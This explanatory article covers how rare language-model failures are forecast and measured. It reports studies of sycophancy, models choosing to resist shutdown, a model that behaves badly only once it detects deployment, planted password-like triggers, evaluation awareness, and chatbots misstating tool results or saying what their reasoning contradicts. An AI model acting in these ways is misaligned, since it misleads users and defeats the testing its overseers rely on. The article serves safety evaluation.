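| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
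| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold step adds 0.41 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by two-thirds.

The same line helps forecast the deployment failure probability, the chance of at least one failure over all responses. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing a failure probability for each prompt. They draw most of these from the measured values and use the line for prompts beyond the range of the test. In the example, the worst 1% of prompts alone would give a 39% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 responses, and a 99% chance in 100,000.

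### Why the line might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem does for maximums roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three distributions, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a high value x is

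1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in x.

The Gumbel assumption comes from an analogy with training, where −log p for the correct text tends to fall as a power law in the amount of computing power used. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall in the same way. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and under the other two distributions the line bends. All three columns below agree with the two measured thresholds.

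| Share of prompts | Bends down (Weibull) | Straight (Gumbel) | Bends up (Fréchet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

In the Weibull column, each step in the score is half the previous one, so the failure probability never exceeds 0.05, no matter how many prompts arrive. In the Fréchet column, each step is 1.5 times the previous one.

The forecast also depends on chance in the choice of test prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-1,000 threshold depends on a single prompt. If that prompt had a failure probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the line through the two thresholds would put the one-in-100,000 threshold at 0.29. If it had 0.005, the line would put it at 0.04. Fitting ten points reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

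### How the forecasts did

In Jones and colleagues' main test, a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The researchers chose one harmful sentence per subject and calculated the probability that a model would respond to a prompt with exactly that sentence. They did this to save money, because it takes a single run of the model per prompt and avoids sampling and judging responses. For four Anthropic models, they used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

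For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p. This amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, calculated from the logarithmic errors they report. A factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
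|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful sentence, deployment failure probability | 19 | 330 |
| Harmful keyword, share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misaligned choice, worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice, share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The worst-prompt forecasts for harmful sentences were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was a factor of 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, because even a model that gives harmful instructions will seldom use any one exact sentence. A large factor between two tiny probabilities may not matter in practice, but it would matter to a developer who needs to know whether to expect one failure a year or five a day.

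Underestimates are the more dangerous error, since they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst prompt's risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. More test prompts helped the line much more than the log-normal fit, probably because the top ten of 1,000 prompts are further into the tail than the top ten of 100.

In a smaller test that came closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. They kept only subjects on which none of an initial 100 prompts had drawn out that information half the time. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that the worst untested prompt would be as bad as the worst tested one was off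 by a factor of about 3. The probabilities in this test were much larger than those of exact sentences, so the forecasts had less room to be wrong by a large factor.

The misaligned choices came from 107 questions with two possible answers, such as whether to accept a temporary shutdown or resist it. The test varied the system prompt, using 100,000 that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet up as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. When no tested system prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well on averages over ten questions. The questions were artificial, and a model that chooses "resist" when answering one might not resist a real shutdown.

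No forecast covered much more than a thousand times the number of prompts tested, because checking it required running the larger set too. Going from 1,000 prompts to the three billion that ChatGPT receives in a day means extending the line by a factor of three million. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but the error from any bend in the line would grow over a much longer range. When they used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the extrapolation.

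Angell and colleagues forecast without fitting a curve. They put 30% of their reworded harmful requests in a test set and calculated what share had failure probabilities above various thresholds. They used these shares to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the method can't forecast a failure probability higher than the highest in the test set. The evaluation was also fairly easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split would put some from practically every request in the test set. The results therefore show that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them on new requests.

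### The chance that a random prompt produces a given output

Another line of research tries to estimate the probability directly. It began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which named the problem low-probability estimation. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt either produces a given token or doesn't, and all the chance lies in which prompt arrives. The task is to estimate

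P(the model's next token is t), for a prompt drawn at random from a known distribution

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. It ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

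One approach is to search for prompts that produce the token. It again uses importance sampling, but on prompts instead of responses, and samples words more often if they raise the token's score. One version adjusts each position in the prompt separately. The other changes one word at a time in a Markov chain, so it can find words that produce the token only in combination.

The other approach models the activations, the internal numbers from which the network computes every token's score. Wu and Hilton split the activations from each prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real prompts into 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. If both parts contribute equally to the token, estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes only about 10,000 prompts,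 but recombining doesn't help if only one part matters. The method also assumes that the parts are independent, though uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Its accuracy stopped improving when Wu and Hilton used many more prompts, so this assumption probably causes much of the error.

Searching was more accurate than using activations. On the four-layer model, the average error score was 1.48 for the Markov chain, 1.92 for the simpler search and 2.16 for recombined activations, against 2.62 for giving the same best guess for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because a search has to find a prompt that produces the output, and sometimes nobody can. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards to an input. The probability of a chosen code is still easy to estimate, because all the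 codes are about equally likely.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

The searches often found no prompt that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error score is infinite for zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice nobody has those. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

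q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from q to p

The tiny number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The factor in front makes an estimate that is ten times too high cost about the same whether the true probability is one in a billion or one in 100,000. The tester chooses α to decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two cost about the same, and at α = 2, without ε, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's score. With Parulekar and Liu's settings for ε and a true probability of one in a billion, the penalties are:

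| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 30 | 3,000 |

For any α, the penalty is zero only when the estimate is exactly right.

Parulekar and Liu also offer a new way to estimate the probability from activations. They fit a distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, draw many artificial activations from it, and score each one by how close the token comes to being the model's top choice. They discard the activations that score below a cut-off, copy the rest, and move the copies slightly at random while keeping them above the cut-off and plausible under the fitted distribution. They then raise the cut-off and repeat until the token is the model's top choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

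On Wu and Hilton's models and prompts, with α = 1.5, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombined activations did better than the new method because they usually overestimated, which the score penalizes only lightly. A developer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

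The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu trace the worst of these to the fitted distribution, which can give the wrong frequency for extreme activations. Some of the artificial activations may also not correspond to any possible prompt. The true values are uncertain too, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. These results concern only single tokens in very small models, a much simpler case than bad medical advice from a deployed product.

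### A trigger that no test prompt contains

Suppose the shop once ran a loyalty scheme with a 60-day return period, and its chatbot quotes 60 days whenever a customer mentions the scheme by name, which happens in one prompt in 100,000. The chatbot very rarely fails on any other prompt. Its failure probability on those prompts reaches one in a billion for one prompt in 100 and one in 100 million for one prompt in 1,000.

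A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no mention of the scheme. If it contains none, extending the straight line gives a failure probability of about one in 2 million for the worst of 100,000 prompts. But 100,000 prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that mentions the scheme, and the chatbot answers every such prompt incorrectly.

A better curve would not have helped. A second chatbot that had no information about the scheme but was otherwise identical would produce the same measurements in 99% of tests. Any method that uses only those measurements must then give both chatbots the same forecast, which will be badly wrong for one of them. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger, the shop would need to test about 300,000 prompts, three times as many as it wanted to forecast.

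Extreme value theory doesn't rule this out, because it describes what happens once a sample is large enough, and nobody can tell from 1,000 prompts whether 1,000 is enough. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Someone could also plant a trigger on purpose by tampering with the training data. Wu and Hilton consider an especially hard case, a model that tries to detect whether it is still in training and behaves badly only once it is in use. The trigger could then be anything that distinguishes a customer from a tester.

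The best reply is that real faults are seldom so isolated. Customers who misspell the scheme's name, or ask about loyalty points in general, might raise the chance of a wrong answer from one in a billion to one in 10,000. A test that counts failures would miss this increase, but one that measures probabilities could detect it, and the line would steepen. Jones and colleagues' results give this reply some support, because their forecasts would have failed far more often if sudden jumps were common. But one model following one set of instructions wrote all their prompts on a subject, and these are probably more alike than prompts from millions of customers. Someone planting a trigger also has good reason to choose a meaningless string with no near misses.

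Developers can also search for bad prompts instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find prompts so strange that no user would ever send them, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. A search works best when a prompt that is close to the trigger also changes the model's output. If the trigger works like a password, a nearly correct guess produces the same output as a completely wrong one.

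Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of prompts wide enough to include anything the model might receive. Such a distribution would include the password, but with an extremely small probability. If the password is ten tokens long and each token is chosen at random from 50,000, a random ten-token string matches it about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. The probabilities estimated in experiments so far go no lower than one in a billion. Modelling activations avoids having to find the password, but both methods described here model them using prompts that almost certainly don't contain it.

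For the loyalty scheme, the shop could more simply list every scheme and return policy it has ever had and test prompts about each one. This would reveal the fault within minutes without extrapolation, but it only finds triggers that someone thought to list.

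## Why a tested failure rate can differ from the rate in use

By testing a prompt about each of its old schemes, the shop can learn which questions its chatbot gets wrong, but not how often customers ask them. A failure rate belongs to a model together with a prompt distribution, so it can rise without any change to the model. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of medical ones. If 1% of the prompts in a test are medical, the failure rate is

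0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

If 20% of the prompts in use are medical, it is

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%

which is about seven times higher.

A tester who knows both mixes can correct for the difference by reweighting. As in importance sampling, she weights each test result, here by the share of that kind of prompt in use divided by its share in the test. Each medical prompt counts 20 times and each ordinary prompt about 0.81 times. In a test of 10,000 prompts, she should expect about 5 failures on the 100 medical prompts and 10 on the rest, which gives

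(5 × 20 + 10 × 0.81) / 10,000 ≈ 1.08%

The corrected estimate is right on average but imprecise, because nearly all of it comes from those 5 failures. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for 10,000 prompts drawn from real use. A tester who expects many medical questions in use should therefore put more of them in the test.

Reweighting also assumes that the model fails as often on medical prompts in use as on those in the test. This will be wrong if the test prompts are about colds and users ask about combining medicines. Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that the test leaves out.

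### Four causes of a mismatch

A test can differ from real use for at least four reasons:

- Different people use the product. A bank may test its chatbot on questions from staff and then open it to customers, who know less about banking.
- Users adapt. Someone who wants the model to fail can keep changing the prompt until it does.
- The company changes the model or its system prompt. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI had updated the system prompt.
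- The model recognises the test and behaves differently. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from several standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

### Users who look for a failure

Reweighting test results to match use requires knowing how common each kind of prompt is in use. But a user who is trying to cause a failure chooses each prompt after reading the model's last response, so how common each kind is depends on the model being tested.

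Suppose two people want the shop's chatbot to promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow. One sends ten prompts he wrote in advance, each with a 0.1% chance of working. The other starts with the same first prompt but learns from every reply, doubling her chance each time until it reaches 51% on the tenth attempt. His chance of getting the promise at least once is 1%, and hers is 72%. A test that used only their opening prompts would find a failure rate of 0.1% for both.

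A model may seem to have no failure probability at all against users who are trying to make it fail, because they choose their prompts in response to its defences. If the operator blocks one trick, they try another. If a trick works and someone posts it online, more people try it, so the failure probability also affects the number of attacks.

Each fixed attack strategy does have a definite probability of success, such as the 72%, so the conclusion goes too far. Someone willing to estimate how likely each strategy is could also average over them, but the average would mostly reflect her beliefs about people, and one popular post could make it obsolete. Logs of past attacks help somewhat, but they record what people tried against the old defences. A single failure rate may therefore exist, but the model and a set of test prompts don't determine it.

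The shop could more usefully report a conditional result, that a person who can read the replies, uses a stated set of methods and makes ten attempts will succeed 72% of the time. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist someone with particular tools. The shop can then estimate separately how many such people there are, and revise that number without repeating the test. An attacker with a better method may succeed more than 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also limit their forecasts of misuse to adversaries who don't adapt.

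Users can also steer a model towards a failure without intending to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort a user's view of reality. Most often, the user asked for validation, received it and built on it. In most of the patterns they found, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on, so tests that use single-message prompts would not capture this.

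### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update went through several kinds of checks before release. A week after releasing it, the company published an explanation of why the checks didn't stop it.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't prevent the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
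| Safety tests | No problem reported | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Ratings and usage data didn't measure sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | The company gave more weight to the trial |

Because the trial used real customers with their own questions, different prompts can't be the whole explanation. The larger problem was what OpenAI measured. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the trial then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model trained to please users will do well on a test of whether it pleases them. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe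 potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions than to the average conversation.

A direct test for sycophancy might not have needed much data. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic responses from 1% to 3%, for example, a good judge that compared 1,000 responses from each version would probably have detected the difference. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

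OpenAI also acknowledged that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery probably does more harm in such advice than in answers to coding requests, so this change in use may have made the old tests less adequate.

The account is limited as evidence because OpenAI calls its explanation of the training an early assessment and doesn't report how often the model was sycophantic. OpenAI also changed the system prompt two days after completing the rollout and began restoring the old model the next day, so a failure rate measured on the Saturday would have been out of date by Monday.

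### Hard prompts and real conversations

OpenAI's safety reports on its models, called system cards, give failure rates for several kinds of forbidden content on Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models fail. Williams and colleagues compared these rates with the rates in actual ChatGPT conversations for GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that is no longer OpenAI's latest.

| Kind of failure | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Test rate ÷ real rate |
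|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

The hard prompts can show whether a model correctly handles requests that earlier models failed on, but no single factor converts these results into rates in use. Of the five kinds of failure, harassment is the most common in the test, while sexual content is the most common in real conversations. For extremism, four successive models had no failures in the test, even though the rate in real conversations varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

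To forecast the real rates before release, Williams and colleagues simulated a deployment:

1. Take a real conversation with the old model and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have another model judge whether the response contains any of the 20 undesired behaviours.
4. After the release, judge the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

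They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Here are some of the results, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
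| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the last one was off by a factor of 21. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so relying on either method alone would be unwise.

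Not all of the forecasts were made before the release, either. Williams and colleagues registered a set beforehand, then improved the simulation and replaced that set six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Differences between the old and new conversations caused less error than differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations, where any large discrepancy had to come from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a company that replaces one version of a product with the next, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the company opens the product to a new group of users or gives the model new tools.

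The rate of 322 per 100,000 for untrue statements, about 0.3%, counts only cases in which the model's reasoning contradicts its answer, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes in which the two agree. The method also doesn't work for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### Measurements of sensitive conversations

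OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that the company developed with more than 170 clinicians. The report gives estimates from real conversations and from tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
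| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Failure rate on the difficult test, old → new | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
| Reduction in failures on that test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated reduction in real conversations | 65% | 65% | 80% |

The first two rows describe users, not the quality of the responses. Consumers sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.05% is about 1.3 million a day, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. For real conversations, OpenAI published only the relative reduction in failures, which can't be converted into a failure rate without the old rate. Failures fell in both the tests and real conversations, but the tests overstated the improvement for two subjects and slightly understated it for the third.

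OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these figures a lot because such messages are so rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other messages, false positives alone would account for the 0.01%. Clinicians who judged the responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

The October figures can't be reliably combined with the later ones to estimate a failure rate, because they come from different models and periods, use different definitions, and haven't been shown to cover the same conversations. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 responses. The October figures put messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a failure rate of about 50%, but a usable rate requires both counts to come from the same sample.

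Anthropic's study, by Sharma and colleagues, covers a wider range of problems. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. No one read the conversations without permission.

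The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The share of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An app for relationship advice built on the same model could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude's average, just as a change in the share of medical prompts raised the rate in the first example.

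These percentages are not quite failure rates. The ratings for beliefs depend mostly on what the model wrote, but those for actions depend on how much the user delegated, so even a good draft of a difficult message could count toward the percentage. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. The initial filter missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

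### What studies of real traffic miss

A model's maker sees the conversation but usually not what happens afterwards. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect, such as a user who said they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, and consider both figures lower bounds. A user who regrets a message may never return to mention it. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain.

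A user's mood is an imperfect guide to model failures. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. Searching these conversations is a sensible way to find failures, but it would probably miss many cases of sycophancy, since flattery tends to improve people's mood.

These studies also leave out many deployments. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, users who don't share their data, and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Sharma and colleagues covered only consumer conversations. If the shop built its chatbot on either company's model, its customers would appear in neither study. The shop has its own logs, but it gets 10,000 refund questions a month, so a month without failures would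 show only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. Banks, which are used to monitoring their models after release, face the same limit.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these rates, because the conversations are private and the companies mostly use their own models as judges. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public conversations as a partial substitute. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final responses. For three of these models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of those in ChatGPT use.

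That is surprisingly good for prompts two to three years old, and it suggests that a test can still be useful for ordinary chat after the users change. But 95% of the estimates were accurate only to within a factor of about 11, so an auditor using this method could catch a company that understated a failure rate a hundredfold, but not one that reported half the true rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving tools and multistep tasks than for other failures, probably because WildChat contains few such tasks.

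Outsiders also can't yet check the method's accuracy without a company's cooperation. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, could measure it only because they had private data to compare the estimates with. They also compared models from other companies, but had no production data to check those failure rates against. They recommend that AI companies compare public collections of conversations, shared with users' consent, with their own traffic. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the estimates without seeing anyone's private messages.

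## From the probability of failure to expected harm

A bank may know that its chatbot misleads customers in 0.5% of responses and still not know whether preventing this is worth $10,000 or $10 million. For that it needs to know what the failures cost. A simple model multiplies four factors for each type of failure and adds up the results:

expected harm = Σ N × pₖ × aₖ × Lₖ, summed over failure types k

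| Factor | Meaning | How a company can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Responses in the period | Count them in the logs |
| p | Probability that a response is a failure of this type | Test the model or check real conversations, allowing for the judge's errors |
| a | Chance that someone acts on the failure | Compare what misled and correctly informed customers do |
| L | Average loss when someone acts on it | Look at refunds, complaints, insurance claims and court awards |

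For the invented shop, this gives 10,000 × 4% × 10% × $120 = $4,800 a month, as before. N and L roughly cover what banks call exposure, one part of a model's materiality.

The third factor, reliance, is hard to measure because some people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Suppose 13% of the customers whom the chatbot told "60 days" try to return their shoes late, but so do 3% of those it told "30 days". The chatbot then accounts for only the difference, 10 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the two groups are otherwise alike. For an agent that pays refunds by itself, reliance is 100%.

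Multiplying averages also misstates expected harm when the factors are correlated. If half of the wrong answers would each lose $20 when acted on and the other half $380, the average loss is $200. If people act on 10% of wrong answers overall, the formula gives an expected loss of $20 per wrong answer. But if people double-check the expensive questions, and so act on 18% of the $20 errors and 2% of the $380 errors, the true expected loss is $5.60. If those two rates are reversed, it is $34.40. Treating the $20 and $380 errors as separate failure types corrects the estimate, provided the company has enough data on each.

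### A common error and a rare disaster

Take a customer-service agent that gives a million responses a year and can fail in two ways. It can misstate a policy, or it can do something disastrous, such as sending a business customer's payroll to a fraudster.

| | Misstated policy | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.5% | one in a million |
| Expected failures a year | 5,000 | 1 |
| Chance that the failure takes effect | 10% | 100% |
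| Loss each time | $200 | $5 million |
| Expected harm a year | $100,000 | $5 million |

The disaster makes up 98% of the expected harm. Yet if failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't happen in a given year. After such a year, the company's accounts show a loss of about $100,000, and a manager who relies on them will underestimate the average annual loss by a factor of 51.

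The company can measure the rate of misstated policies well. By testing 10,000 responses, it can estimate the 0.5% rate to within about 0.14 percentage points, which puts the expected harm between roughly $72,000 and $128,000. If a full year of a million responses passes without the disaster, the company can conclude only that the chance per response is probably below three in a million, so the expected harm could still be $15 million. If one expert puts the chance at one in 10 million and another at one in 100,000, their estimates of the expected harm are $500,000 and $50 million. The $5 million loss is also a guess if the disaster has never happened.

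The total therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of the disaster, which is the number the company knows least about. Halving the rate of misstated policies would save $50,000. Lowering the probability of the disaster by 1% would save just as much, but no affordable test could detect the change.

### What expected shortfall adds

An average doesn't show how bad a bad year can be. Expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. Value at risk (VaR), which JPMorgan relied on before the London Whale losses, gives only the point where those worst years begin. Here are three agents with the same expected harm and independent failures:

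| A million responses a year | Average loss | Chance of a year without loss | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 losses of $200 on average | $5 million | practically zero | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| One-in-a-million failure costing $5 million | $5 million | 37% | $15 million | $17 million |
| One-in-100-million failure costing $500 million | $5 million | 99% | zero | $100 million |

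The third agent ranks as the safest by VaR because its disaster happens in only 1% of years, outside the 95% that VaR covers, but it ranks as the most dangerous by expected shortfall.

Suppose the company that runs the agent has $12 million in reserves. It can easily absorb the losses in the first row. In the second, it has an 8% chance each year of three or more failures, which would bankrupt it. In the third, it has a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year. Because the company can lose no more than its $12 million, its own expected loss is about $120,000 a year, and the victims bear the other $4.9 million of expected harm. A company that counts only its own losses therefore has little reason to prevent the worst failure of the three.

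Expected shortfall doesn't make the rare probability easier to measure. In the third row it is proportional to that probability, so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is also higher when failures share a cause.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a small case about airfares, Air Canada was held liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

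Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia that decides small claims. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed a duty of care.
2. What the chatbot told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Air Canada had been negligent.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer.
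5. This reliance caused a loss.

The second, fourth and fifth correspond to failure, reliance and loss in the formula. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Nor did the link to the correct page help, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes it lists actually give damages of C$670.88, because of two C$10 slips in addition.)

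Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The reasoning would also apply to a language model, because it depends on whose website the answer appeared on, not on how the software produced it.

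Liability is usually smaller than harm because many people never claim. If 500 customers each lose $200 and one in ten claims and wins, the harm is $100,000 but the company pays $10,000 in damages. A single claim can also be very large. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google. The company alleges that AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, invented a lawsuit against it by a state attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The amount sought is over 100,000 times what Moffatt won, though both cases are about a false statement. The claim against Google may fail or settle for much less, but an average loss calculated from cases like Moffatt's would not account for the possibility of a loss that large.

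### What insurers do

If companies could buy insurance, it would turn an uncertain loss into a known cost. The premium has to cover the insurer's expected claims and expenses, plus some compensation for the risk of a year with very large claims. For the disaster in the example, the insurer would have to charge more than $5 million a year, or more than $50 million if the pessimistic expert is right.

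Many insurers have started to exclude AI losses. Before 2026, most policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover some of these losses by default, which insurers call "silent AI" cover. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard clauses, available since January 2026, that let insurers remove generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. It also reported that no admitted product, meaning one approved by a state regulator, was available to replace the excluded cover.

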